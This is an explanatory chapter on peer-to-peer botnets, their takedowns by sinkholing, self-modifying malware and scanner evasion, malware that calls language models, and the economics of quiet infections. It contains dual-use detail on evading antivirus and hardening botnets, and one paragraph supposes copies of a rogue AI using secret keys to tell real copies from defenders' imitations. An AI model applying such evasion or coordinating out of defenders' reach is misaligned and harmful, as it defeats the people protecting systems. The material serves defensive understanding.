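Conficker's bot-to-bot channel supplemented its domain names. In a peer-to-peer (P2P) botnet, such a channel is the main one and sometimes the only one. Early examples were Nugache in 2006 and Storm in 2007. Sality added a P2P network in 2008, which ran until 31 August 2026.

### How an order travels without a server

Each machine in a P2P botnet keeps a peer list of other infected machines' internet addresses. *Sality* (Falliere, 2011), a Symantec report, describes how the Sality malware spread by attaching itself to program files. Every file it infected carried a copy of the infecting machine's peer list, with up to 1,000 addresses, so anyone who opened the file on a clean computer started a new bot that already had others to contact.

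Home routers and company firewalls block incoming connections to most infected machines. The machines that outsiders can reach form the backbone of the network, and in Sality they are called super peers. A new Sality bot asked a super peer to test whether it was reachable. The super peer tried to contact the bot and, if it got a reply, added the bot to its own list as another super peer. Kelihos, a spam botnet, had a similar division. *Application for a Search Warrant* (Peterson, 2017), an FBI agent's sworn statement, puts the reachable machines at about 10% of that network. The other 90% had to check in with them regularly to get orders.

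Every 40 minutes, a Sality bot contacted all the super peers on its list and sent each one the number of the latest order it held. Whichever had the later order then sent it to the other. An order that the operator gave to a few super peers therefore spread to the rest of the network over successive rounds, a process engineers call gossip. Sality's orders were lists of web addresses from which the bots downloaded other malware.

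The same rounds kept the peer lists up to date. A bot raised a super peer's score each time the super peer answered correctly and lowered it each time the super peer failed to. The bot deleted super peers with very low scores, unless its list was already short. When its list had room, it asked other super peers for new addresses and received one at a time, picked at random from those with a positive score. This let the network lose many super peers without anyone having to repair it.

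### Relaying an order and issuing one

Since any machine can pass on an order, the bots need a way to reject forgeries. Sality's operator signed orders with a private key, as Conficker's author did with updates, so a machine could relay an order but not alter it or write a new one. The signature covered the order's sequence number, and bots ignored any order that was not newer than the one they had, so defenders could not undo an order by resending an old one.

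Storm lacked signatures, and researchers showed in 2008 that anybody could make its bots run a program of their choice. The third version of Sality's network used signatures for its list of web addresses but not for the programs stored there, so anyone who gained control of one of those addresses could have taken over the botnet by replacing the program. Version 4, which appeared in late 2010, required a signature on the programs too. But it used a new key and formed a separate network, and the much larger version 3 network kept the flaw.

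A signature proves who wrote an order, but not that the machine delivering it is a genuine bot or that the peer addresses that machine supplies belong to genuine bots. Once most botnets signed their orders, defenders concentrated on this weakness.

### Counting the bots

Before defenders can isolate a P2P botnet, they have to identify its machines. A crawler requests addresses from one bot's peer list, then from the lists of the bots at those addresses, and so on. It can collect thousands of super peers quickly, but in most botnets the lists leave out machines behind firewalls. To find those, defenders set up a false peer, or sensor, which is their own computer running the botnet's protocol, and get it onto as many peer lists as they can. Machines behind firewalls then contact the sensor when they routinely contact the peers on their lists.

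Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues compared the two methods in *SoK: P2PWNED* (2013). They analyzed 12 P2P botnet variants and crawled all 11 separate networks that were still active in November 2012. They also placed sensors in seven of them. The table gives the number of internet addresses each method found in 24 hours in four of those seven networks.

| Network | Crawler | Sensor | Sensor total as a multiple of the crawler's |
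|---|---|---|---|
| Sality version 3 | 22,351 | 912,090 | 41 |
| Sality version 4 | 2,113 | 95,809 | 45 |
| GameOver Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 | 3 |
| ZeroAccess version 2 (largest network) | 350,436 | 443,039 | 1.3 |

The two methods nearly agreed on ZeroAccess, because its bots also put firewalled machines on their peer lists, but they differed by a factor of 41 on Sality. As with Conficker, the sensor figures overstate the number of machines because addresses change. GameOver Zeus gave each bot a fixed identifier, which made it possible to measure this error. Its sensor recorded about 140,000 identifiers, and counting addresses instead overstated the number of bots by nearly 40%. An error of that size is far too small to explain the difference on Sality.

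Symantec had already underestimated Sality this way. In an early crawl, it found about 12,000 reachable machines in two days and guessed that the whole botnet was about ten times that size. By July 2011, Falliere's false peer was in contact with more than a million addresses a day. A takedown limited to the machines on the crawler's list would have missed most of the botnet.

### Replacing the peer lists

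According to Rossow and colleagues, P2P botnets are vulnerable because the bots must cooperate with other machines for the network to work but cannot check whether those machines are genuine. Defenders can therefore add the addresses of their own sinkholes to the bots' peer lists, then delete or corrupt the genuine entries until the bots can reach only sinkholes. If the botnet has a fallback channel, defenders have to block that too, or the isolated bots will use it to fetch a new list.

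An invented example shows how fast this could work. Suppose a bot starts with 1,000 genuine entries, and defenders replace 10% of those that remain in every 40-minute round. A day has 36 rounds, so the share left after a day is

0.9^36 ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. That is still more than 20 genuine peers, and a single one may be enough to deliver a signed order. On average, it would take 66 rounds, or 44 hours, to leave the bot with less than one.

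The example assumes that no genuine entries come back. If genuine addresses also replace 2% of the sinkhole entries in each round, the genuine share levels off at 0.02/(0.10 + 0.02), or about 17%, however long the attack goes on. Defenders therefore have to both clear the lists of ordinary bots and stop the super peers from handing out genuine addresses.

Rossow and colleagues built prototypes of such attacks and tried them on live botnets. Kelihos was easy to attack because its bots let a newly received peer list replace their existing one. ZeroAccess was not much harder. Its second version accepted unsolicited peer lists and kept the 256 most recent entries, so the researchers could overwrite a bot's entire list. GameOver Zeus, by contrast, automatically blocked any computer that contacted it too often, and its bots switched to a fallback after seven days without an update.

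The researchers called Sality "extremely resilient" to sinkholing because new entries in a bot's peer list could overwrite only those with low scores. They earned high scores for their sinkholes by following the protocol exactly, and genuine super peers then recommended the sinkholes to firewalled machines. Removing genuine super peers that also had high scores was harder. The researchers found a flaw that let them spoil those entries, but only on machines they could contact directly, which excluded all those behind a firewall.

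Resistance to attack did not reliably predict how long a botnet lasted. ZeroAccess was among the longest-surviving families in the study, even though it was fairly easy to sinkhole. A botnet can therefore last a long time because little effort has gone into stopping it.

### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus, which appeared in September 2011, stole banking passwords and installed the Cryptolocker ransomware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware* gives an estimate of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers. The FBI blamed the botnet for more than $100 million in losses.

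GameOver Zeus's fallback was a domain generation algorithm (DGA) that produced 1,000 domain names a week. Rossow and colleagues had concluded that a lasting takedown would require combining an attack on the peer lists with action by the domain registries. Law enforcement agencies and security companies did both on 30 May 2014. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes how they worked out each week's domain names and pointed them to sinkholes, while a controlled peer list spread from bot to bot and prevented the operators from adding new peers. The defenders also took the operators' own servers offline to keep the operators from responding in the first few hours.

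The domains were a smaller problem than those of Conficker's version C because there were far fewer of them and they used only six endings. Prosecutors charged a Russian man, Evgeniy Bogachev, as an administrator of the botnet.

### Kelihos

Kelihos appeared in late 2010, shortly after defenders dismantled its predecessor, Waledac. Microsoft and the security company Kaspersky took over the first version in September 2011, when it had about 40,000 machines. By March 2012 a second version had more than 118,000. *Waledac Kelihos Botnet Takeover, Detection and Protection* (Stone-Gross, 2012) reports that researchers put false entries in the bots' peer lists, and that these spread through the network until they had replaced all the real ones. A third version followed with much the same design. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* dates the fifth version to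 the summer of 2013 and puts its size at 50,000 to 75,000 machines.

Replacing the peer lists took the machines away from the operator, but he could get others. Peterson identifies him as Peter Levashov, a Russian who paid a group of 10 to 20 affiliates to infect computers. Levashov could also update the malware on nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours, and such updates had already gone out after researchers set up sinkholes or published the malware's weaknesses. The FBI therefore asked the court to let it wait a week before notifying the computers' owners.

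The operation against Kelihos began on 6 April 2017, and police arrested Levashov in Spain at about the same time. The FBI and its partners sent the bots a peer list that led only to a sinkhole. They also used Kelihos's filter list, which told bots which addresses to ignore, to cut the bots off from the real super peers. Isolated bots were programmed to request a new peer list from one of three domains, which Kelihos's administrators called "Golden Parachute Domains". A court ordered the registries to redirect those domains.

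In the first nine days, 52,755 infected computers contacted the sinkhole. Peterson reported 7,694 for the second half of November. The FBI was by then applying for its 16th warrant, because each one could last at most 14 days. He attributed the decline to the cleanup of infected machines, though sinkhole data cannot show whether a computer was cleaned or thrown away. Levashov's arrest also makes it hard to say how much the technical operation achieved on its own. Defenders had used sinkholes to take machines from two earlier versions of Kelihos while he was free, and he rebuilt the botnet both times.

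### Sality

Sality first appeared in June 2003 as a virus that emailed stolen passwords to its author. Later versions downloaded other malware from fixed web addresses, which defenders could easily block. Falliere believed the author added P2P networking in 2008 to fix this. The two surviving networks, versions 3 and 4, had the same operator but different keys.

Sality needed little attention from its operator because it spread whenever people shared infected files or USB drives. Kleissner's *Sality* (2015) estimated about 4 million infections worldwide. By August 2026, just over 15,000 infected machines remained, and the operator mostly used them to steal small amounts of cryptocurrency.

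CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in Sality's design. Sality accepted as a peer any publicly reachable machine that answered correctly, without checking its identity. The operator also could not update the part of the malware that managed the network. That code was inside infected program files on each computer, and its appearance varied from copy to copy. A new version would have competed with the old one for the same files, splitting the botnet instead of upgrading it. Flaws in Sality's protocol were therefore permanent, whereas Levashov could respond to published research within a day.

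On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike manipulated the check that bots ran every 40 minutes so that they invalidated their entries for genuine super peers. It then filled the space with sinkholes. The reputation scores that had protected Sality in 2013 could now help the defenders, because a sinkhole that is always online earns a better score than a home computer that is switched off at night.

CrowdStrike isolated the super peers first, which stopped orders from spreading. It could not contact the firewalled machines that made up most of the botnet, so it waited for each one to contact a sinkhole during its normal round. The sinkhole's reply then cleared the machine's peer list. Rossow and colleagues had not found a way to do this 13 years earlier. Tillmann Werner, one of their co-authors, who now works at CrowdStrike, told Reuters that this was the company's most complex botnet takeover so far.

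Sality had no fallback channel, but Rossow and colleagues had warned that malware Sality had already downloaded might help the operator recover. Authorities also acted against the web addresses in Sality's latest orders so that bots could not fetch new malware during the operation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes domain seizures in the United States and similar action in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania.

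The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that the operator remains unidentified and at large, and that CrowdStrike places the group in Bashkortostan, the Russian region that includes Salavat. A bot would still accept a new order that reached it, unless the operator has lost the private key. CrowdStrike describes the firewalled machines as permanently isolated, but that description does not cover machines infected later. An infected file that has been on a USB drive since before the operation may still contain a list of the old super peers. Defenders therefore need to keep their sinkholes running to catch any machine that such a file infects.

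### Mozi and the signing key

Mozi infected home routers, cameras and other small devices. It used a distributed hash table, the kind of shared directory that Glassworm later borrowed from BitTorrent. Researchers discovered it in 2019, and it went on to infect more than 1.5 million devices. Chinese authorities arrested its creators in 2021, according to The Record, but the botnet kept running. Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* reports that the security company ESET was still tracking more than 200,000 bots in 2023.

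Mozi's activity collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. Some weeks later, ESET found that somebody had sent bots a message eight times with instructions to download and install an update. The update stopped the original malware and replaced it. The replacement still started whenever the device restarted, but it could not communicate with the rest of the botnet. The sender had signed the message with the correct private key.

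ESET suggested that the senders were either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced the creators to cooperate. The senders had the key, so the bots accepted their order as genuine, and they did not need false peers or months of work on peer lists. Signatures protect a P2P botnet from outsiders, but they give complete control to anyone who gets hold of the key, however many machines the network spans.

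### What stronger peer authentication would change

Decentralisation delayed these takedowns but did not prevent them. GameOver Zeus lasted less than three years, while Sality's P2P network lasted more than 18. Sality's design was harder to attack, but neglect probably also helped it last. Falliere complained as early as 2011 that the botnet had not received the attention it deserved.

A botnet would resist peer-list attacks better if each machine had to prove that the operator had admitted it. The operator could give each new bot a signed certificate, and the bots could refuse to list any machine without one. Defenders could then no longer join just by following the protocol, and false entries would work only if they pointed to certified machines.

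Rossow and colleagues thought secure authentication conflicted with the P2P design, because authentication requires a central authority that every machine trusts. A server that issued certificates would give defenders a fixed target again. Seizing it would leave existing bots connected but stop new ones from joining. With such a server, Sality would have lost one of its main advantages, because a computer infected from a USB drive could not have joined without first reaching the server.

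Determined defenders could get past certificates too, by infecting a computer of their own and waiting for the operator to admit it, or by copying a certificate from a victim's machine. But they would need many certificates to fill thousands of peer lists, and the operator could revoke any that looked suspicious. Academics had published several more resistant designs by 2013, though Rossow and colleagues knew of no real botnet that used them.

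Copies of a rogue AI would also need a way to recognise one another. If they ran on an open-weight model, a defender could run the same model and imitate a copy closely. The copies could use secret keys to tell real copies from imitations, but they would have to store those keys on computers that other people own and can examine.

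## Malware that changes its own code

Sality's copies looked different from one another, which helped them get past antivirus scanners. The simplest scanners search files for signatures, which are short sequences of bytes from known malware. A signature works only if the same bytes appear in every copy, so malware authors found ways to change the bytes from one copy to the next.

### Four ways to change a program's appearance

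An encrypted virus stores most of its code in scrambled form, often with a different key for each copy. A short routine, the decryptor, unscrambles the code when the program runs. The decryptor has to stay unscrambled, and in the earliest encrypted viruses it was identical in every copy, so scanners searched for it. Mark Washburn wrote the 1260 virus in 1990 to show the limits of such scanning. Every copy encrypted the same main code, but the virus also scattered useless instructions through the decryptor, which is why many researchers count it as the first polymorphic virus.

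Fully polymorphic malware generates a new decryptor for each copy. In the early 1990s, a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, which less skilled authors could attach to their own viruses to make them polymorphic. Its decryptors had so little in common that no simple signature covered them all. But the body of each virus stayed the same, and it appeared decrypted in memory whenever the virus ran.

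Metamorphic malware rewrites all of its code, so it has no body of code that stays the same between copies. Simile, a Windows virus from 2002, translated its own instructions into a simpler internal form, removed the padding left by the previous generation, rearranged and expanded the result, and turned it back into machine code. About 90% of the virus's code was for this process. Its instructions differed from copy to copy even in memory, but its behaviour, infecting files and displaying messages on certain dates, stayed the same.

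With server-side polymorphism, attackers produce the variants on their own computers before sending them out. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) describes how the people behind the Storm botnet delivered thousands of different-looking program files by regularly changing the layers wrapped around the malware. The bot inside did the same job each time. Defenders who captured Simile could study its whole rewriting engine, but those who captured Storm had only the engine's output. However, Storm's variation depended on people keeping the servers running.

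### Why no scanner can be perfect

Fred Cohen, one of the first academics to study computer viruses, proved in 1987 that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. If such a detector D existed, someone could write a program P that runs D on P's own code. If D reports a virus, P stops without copying itself, so it isn't a virus. If D reports that P is clean, P copies itself into other files, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so a detector that is always right can't exist. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

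Cohen's argument needs a different P for each detector, so every virus might still have some detector that detects it. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that some viruses have no such detector. Their virus contains a test routine and spreads only if the routine does not identify it as a virus. As it spreads, it replaces the routine with a random program. That program could be any detector, so for every detector there is a possible copy of the virus that defeats it, just as P defeats D. The result holds even for a detector that may confuse this virus with other viruses, provided it never flags a clean program.

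Chess and White expected little immediate effect on real antivirus software. There are about 10^2,408 possible sequences of 1,000 bytes, so a real copy of the virus would practically never contain a given detector of that length. Virus writers noticed the idea anyway. *Zmist Opportunities* (Ferrie and Ször, 2001) reports that within months of Chess and White's conference talk, a Russian virus writer called Zombie had published an article titled "Undetectable Virus Technology".

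Both proofs allow programs of any length. If a virus has a maximum length, a detector could in principle check every form it can take, but *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete* (Spinellis, 2003) shows that this may take far too long. The paper proves that a detector for one particular strain could also solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A virus could test one combination in each generation and change its form when it found one that worked. To decide whether a file in the changed form can be a descendant of the original, the detector has to determine whether the formula has a solution. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations, and the known general methods can take exponential time in the worst case.

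### How detection works anyway

These proofs rule out a scanner that is never wrong, but antivirus companies only need one that is right about most of the programs their customers encounter, and they can correct it after a mistake. They would also be willing to block Cohen's program P even if it never copied itself.

Scanners can detect most encrypted and polymorphic malware through emulation. They run a suspicious file inside a simulated computer, let it decrypt itself and then search for the unchanging body. Because users won't wait long, emulators stop after a set amount of work, and some malware performs long, pointless calculations to outlast them.

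Behaviour monitoring tracks what a program does, such as encrypting hundreds of documents in a minute. One rule can therefore catch every variant of a metamorphic virus, even though the code differs from copy to copy.

Reputation systems consider how common a file is and who signed it. Constant variation makes malware easier for these systems to flag, because each new copy is a file that nobody has seen before. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations. Its genuine signature from a little-known company got it past the first check, but the security software then flagged the signer as rare and the file's contents as so random that they were probably compressed or encrypted.

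All three methods can raise false alarms, and an antivirus company soon loses customers if its scanner blocks legitimate software. Iliopoulos and colleagues point out that these companies therefore tend to let doubtful programs through, which favours malware that resembles ordinary software.

### Has malware ever evolved?

Iliopoulos and colleagues distinguish changes in appearance, which they call "cryptic variation", from changes in function, such as finding a new way into a machine. Sality's variation was cryptic, so every copy kept the same flaws in its network protocol. When Iliopoulos and colleagues first presented their paper in 2008, they knew of no malware designed to change its function from one generation to the next.

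Evolution by natural selection requires copying, inherited variation and differences in how well the variants reproduce. Malware has occasionally met all these conditions by accident. One copy of CIH, a Windows virus of the late 1990s, was corrupted in a nonessential part of its code. It could still spread, but most scanners missed it. A bug in Microsoft Word also corrupted macro viruses, which are stored in documents, creating thousands of variants. Many of these still worked because Word skipped the broken lines, and a single intact command was enough to copy the virus.

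The paper's CIH example suggests that copies of a virus can differ in reproductive success without functional variation, though the paper claims this never happens. A copy that scanners miss can outlast one they catch, even if both do the same thing. But escaping a signature is a small step, and the paper describes no case in which such accidental changes accumulated to produce a new ability.

One obstacle to malware evolving through random changes is that such changes usually break a program. Instructions for the x86 processors used in most PCs vary in length, so one altered byte can make the processor misread the instructions that follow. A wrong address can send it to the wrong part of memory. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate that a fraction of a percent of mutations to x86 code are harmless. They write that, ideally, 10 to 40% should be harmless for complex abilities to evolve.

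To see how much this matters, suppose that 0.5% of changes to ordinary code are harmless, compared with 25% in a language built for evolution. The chances of surviving five random changes in a row are

0.005^5 ≈ 3 × 10^-12 and 0.25^5 ≈ 0.001

or about three in a trillion and one in a thousand.

Researchers have built such languages. Avida is a laboratory system in which small programs copy themselves and mutate. Complex functions have evolved in it from simple ones within days. Iliopoulos and colleagues suggested that malware could get a similar benefit by absorbing whole working functions from other software instead of altering single bytes. They argued that malware could pass through tens of thousands of generations in a few weeks. For comparison, bacteria in one long experiment took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate.

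This was a theoretical model, and earlier attempts at self-evolving malware had failed. In 1994, Spafford thought such malware might need to be larger than the operating system. Sperl (2011), in *Taking the redpill*, ran artificial evolution on an ordinary x86 system, but natural selection was nearly absent, so the experiment could not show whether programs would adapt to antivirus software, which Sperl expected to be a strong selective pressure in the wild. Iliopoulos and colleagues thought that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, as it often does in biology, which might not suit the malware's author.

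### Malware that calls on a language model

A language model has learned from large amounts of working code, so it can rewrite a program without changing it at random. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described the first malware the group had found that used a language model while running. The table includes two malware families from the group's later reports and PromptLock, which ESET discovered.

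| Malware | What the model supplied | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's own code | In testing, with self-updating switched off |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands for collecting documents and system information | Russian state hackers used it against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | Code to download and run other malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Taps and swipes for controlling an Android phone | A functioning backdoor, but not found in Google's app store |
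| PromptLock | Scripts to find, steal and encrypt files | A university prototype |

Only PROMPTFLUX was supposed to rewrite itself. It prompted Google's Gemini model for code that antivirus software would not recognise, and one version was meant to replace all of its source code every hour. But its developer had disabled the function that would install the new code, and the samples could not break into a device or network. Each hourly rewrite also had to keep the same Gemini access key, so defenders would have had something constant to look for even if PROMPTFLUX had worked.

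The other families used a model to write code or choose actions for a task that people had set. PROMPTSTEAL's requests always listed the same kinds of information to collect, so the model could vary the wording of the commands but not their purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a similar pattern in HONESTCUE, whose requests looked harmless on their own because they described an ordinary program for downloading and opening a file.

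### What dependence on a provider exposes

Malware that needs a commercial model has a weak point much like a fixed C2 address, because the provider can see the requests, trace the access key to an account and close that account. Google disabled the accounts and other assets it linked to PROMPTFLUX. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the group's C2 domain and encryption key, which Google then used to disrupt the group's campaign. Even Xanthorox, a criminal service that its sellers advertised as a private, self-hosted AI, ran on commercial models, including Gemini.

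Attackers have ways around this. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen access tokens to reach an open-weight model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. PROMPTSPY's operators could send it new Gemini keys through their C2 channel, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). Closing one account might therefore not stop PROMPTSPY, though it would then depend on both the C2 channel and the provider.

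The May report also describes CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which Russia-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. A model had apparently filled both with harmless-looking code before release, so neither needed a model provider to generate it while running. For example, LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. As with Storm, the attackers controlled the variation from their side.

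PromptLock was a prototype from New York University that used a downloaded open-weight model, so it needed no commercial provider. It did not function outside the laboratory. ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, meaning malware that encrypts files and demands payment. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files, without clearly marking it as academic work.

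The prototype described in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) generated different code on each run, even from identical instructions. In tests on three types of system, the models correctly flagged between 63% and 96% of sensitive files. The paper acknowledges that the prototype could not spread between machines or keep itself installed. It recommends monitoring access to sensitive files and connections to outside models. Monitoring file access would still work against malware that ran its model locally, because ransomware has to open the files it encrypts.

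Malware that runs its model locally doesn't depend on a provider, but it needs suitable hardware. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) note that the models used for the prototype required server-class machines. They tested seven much smaller models on two tasks, listing a computer's folders and writing a backdoor. In its best configuration, a model with 1.5 billion parameters almost always produced working code within five attempts. Even so, they judged the models too demanding for widespread use in malware. At four bits per parameter, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would take up about 750 megabytes, some 200 times the size of WannaCry's main file. Unless the malware also altered the weights, they would be a very large signature for detecting it.

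### How much of it reaches victims

Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, including conventional malware that just used an AI product's name. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and the company's existing methods detected all of them. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers think its developers wrote partly with a language model. All seven appeared within six days.

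The study is weaker evidence about malware that rewrites itself. It looked for exact copies of known files, so it would miss a program that produced a new file for each victim. The data from customers' computers also ended in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX, and the company was assessing its own products.

By November 2026 attackers were using AI for more than changing how malware looks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes a move from simple prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such framework wrote and launched attacks without human input. The flaws it exploited already had patches, so the attacks could work only on systems whose owners had not installed them.

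## Why profit-driven malware stays quiet

Breaking into a machine earns an attacker nothing by itself. Code Red and Slammer had no way to make money from the machines they infected, and their traffic was so heavy that administrators soon noticed it. Later, criminals used infected machines to send spam, steal passwords, relay other people's traffic and mine cryptocurrency. Each of these uses brings in a little money every day the infection lasts, so an operator earns more if the machine's owner never notices the infection.

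Suppose an infected machine earns r dollars a day, and owners and defenders remove infections at a rate of γ per day. An infection then lasts 1/γ days on average and earns r/γ dollars. If mining cryptocurrency at half speed earns $0.10 a day and γ is 0.05, each infection earns $2. Mining at full speed doubles the daily income but makes the computer slow and hot. If that raises γ to 0.15, each infection earns about $1.33.

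### Adylkuzz and WannaCry

In the spring of 2017, two malicious programs exploited the same Windows flaw. WannaCry, a worm released on 12 May, encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand, so its victims knew about it at once. A US official soon put the number of infected computers at more than 300,000. Adylkuzz used its victims' computers to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. The security company Proofpoint believed Adylkuzz had been active since at least 2 May, and perhaps since 24 April, but the public learned of it only after WannaCry.

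Adylkuzz was not a worm. SonicWall's *Attackers use EternalBlue exploit to enroll Adylkuzz mining botnet* reports that the malware could not use the flaw itself. Attackers found vulnerable machines with separate tools and then installed the miner. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers can exploit a serious flaw for days without attracting attention, but it doesn't show that a quiet worm can outlast a loud one. It is also unclear how successful Adylkuzz was. A Proofpoint executive called it "much bigger than WannaCry" but said the company did not know its size. The transfers Proofpoint had found were worth only several thousand dollars.

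### Renting out home internet connections

A residential proxy service sells the use of other people's home internet connections. The customer's traffic passes through a device in somebody's home, so websites see an ordinary household's address. Some customers use these services to compare prices, others to get past fraud checks. The device's owner loses some bandwidth but usually doesn't notice.

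911 S5 was one of the largest such networks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* sets out the charges against Yunhe Wang, whom police arrested in May 2024. Prosecutors allege that from 2014 to July 2022 he infected millions of Windows computers through VPN programs and pirated software. The computers used more than 19 million internet addresses over that time. From 2018 Wang allegedly took in about $99 million, or more than $20 million a year, compared with an estimated $150,000 for Sality.

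His customers' crimes were much easier to notice than his malware. Investigators first focused on 911 S5 while tracing orders that criminals had placed with stolen cards on a US military shopping site. The government also linked the network's addresses to 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims, with losses of more than $5.9 billion.

Some newer proxy botnets consist largely of cheap Android devices that are already infected when sold. The security company HUMAN found the first version of BADBOX on about 74,000 devices in 2023. HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* reports more than a million devices in the second version, and Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reports more than 10 million. Zorz (2026), in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet*, describes a third version, which HUMAN disrupted in November 2026. This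 version enrolled devices in 11 proxy networks and played video ads in windows hidden from the owner. Antivirus programs detected almost none of its newer parts.

Google took action against a similar botnet, XCPE, in late October 2026. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) blames Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, for deliberately infecting more than 1.3 million TV boxes and selling access to them. VPNLab.io's *Google takes down XCPE botnet of 1.3M Android TV boxes* (2026) reports that the malware survived factory resets by reinstalling itself from a protected part of the device. Each sale of an infected box added a victim, so XCPE did not have to search the internet for more. Such searches are one of the main ways defenders notice a worm.

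### Adding removal to the growth model

The equation for Code Red's growth left out removal. With removal included, it becomes

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

As before, I is the number of infected machines and N is the number of vulnerable machines. β (beta) is the earlier infection rate K, now measured per day. The new term, γI, is the number of infections removed per day. In this model, a cleaned machine can catch the infection again.

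At the start, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I. The infection shrinks if β is less than γ and grows if β is greater. Growth stops when new infections only just replace the removed ones, so that β(1 − I/N) = γ. The infected share is then

I/N = 1 − γ/β

In *Directed-graph epidemiological models of computer viruses*, Kephart and White (1991) applied this kind of threshold, long familiar from the study of disease, to computer viruses. Two hypothetical strains show its effect.

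| | Loud strain | Quiet strain |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate per day (β) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Removal rate per day (γ) | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Average length of an infection | 9.6 hours | 20 days |
| Machines that each early case infects (β/γ) | 0.8 | 4 |
| Long-term infected share | 0 | 75% |

The loud strain spreads ten times as fast but dies out. That result depends on defenders removing it from the first day, and real defenders need time to react. Suppose there are a million vulnerable machines, each strain starts on one of them, and nobody removes the loud strain for a week. By then it has infected about 550,000 machines, and defenders removing it at the rate in the table need about 24 more days to eliminate it. When it is gone, the quiet strain, which faces removal from the start, has only about 100 machines. The quiet strain passes 375,000 about 90 days after the start and levels off at 750,000.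 A loud worm can therefore infect most of its targets, as Slammer did, but defenders eventually remove it from them.

Patching lowers β, as it did for Code Red. If owners patched three-quarters of the machines, the quiet strain's β would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, equal to its γ. If they patched any more, the quiet strain would die out too.

The model also assumes that any machine can infect any other. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) extends the threshold to any pattern of connections. The threshold depends on the pattern only through its largest eigenvalue, which measures how well connected the network is. The eigenvalue is 10 if every machine can infect exactly ten others, and also if one central machine connects to 100 others that have no links among themselves. A few well-connected machines can therefore sustain an infection that would otherwise die out.

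An attacker cannot choose β and γ separately, because searching for victims creates traffic that leads defenders to the infected machines. The long-term share of machines infected depends on the ratio of β to γ, so if a more aggressive search doubles β but more than doubles γ, the botnet ends up smaller.

### Loud malware that makes money

Ransomware operators have to reveal the infection to get paid. But they can collect the whole ransom at once, so they lose little if the victim then cleans the machine. Until they demand the ransom, they have the same reason to hide as other malware operators. GameOver Zeus's operators used both methods, quietly stealing banking passwords and installing the Cryptolocker ransomware on some of the botnet's machines.

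Botnets that flood websites with traffic are a better counterexample, because they have to launch conspicuous attacks repeatedly. Krebs on Security (2025), a cybercrime news site, reported that one of them, Aisuru, had outcompeted virtually all other botnets of household devices in a little over a year, even as its attacks broke records. Aisuru could spread despite this attention partly because the owner of an infected camera might not notice that it was helping to knock a distant website offline.

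Internet providers noticed Aisuru because its outgoing attacks disrupted service for other customers. Some providers began sharing lists of its control servers, and authorities in the United States and Europe took an interest. By late October 2025 the operators had adapted the malware so they could rent infected machines to proxy services, which Krebs on Security (2025) called a "more low-key, lucrative and sustainable business".

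A related botnet, Kimwolf, survived for a time by replacing lost machines very quickly. It exploited a weakness in IPIDEA, a large proxy service that rented out home internet connections, to reach other devices in those homes. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Kimwolf recovered from one takedown by growing from almost nothing to 2 million devices in a couple of days. A botnet that spreads this fast (high β) can survive even when its machines are removed very quickly (high γ).

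But Kimwolf's growth depended on a weakness that proxy providers could fix. Synthient, a company that tracks proxy networks, disclosed the weakness on 2 January 2026. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that dozens of providers then patched their networks, which helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces. In March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the servers behind Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other attack botnets, which together had infected more than 3 million devices (Krebs on Security, 2026).

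| Botnet | Main uses | Reported size | Known period of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 | Proxies | 19 million addresses | 2014 to July 2022 |
| BADBOX family | Ad fraud, proxies | 10 million devices (second version) | 2023 or earlier to November 2026 |
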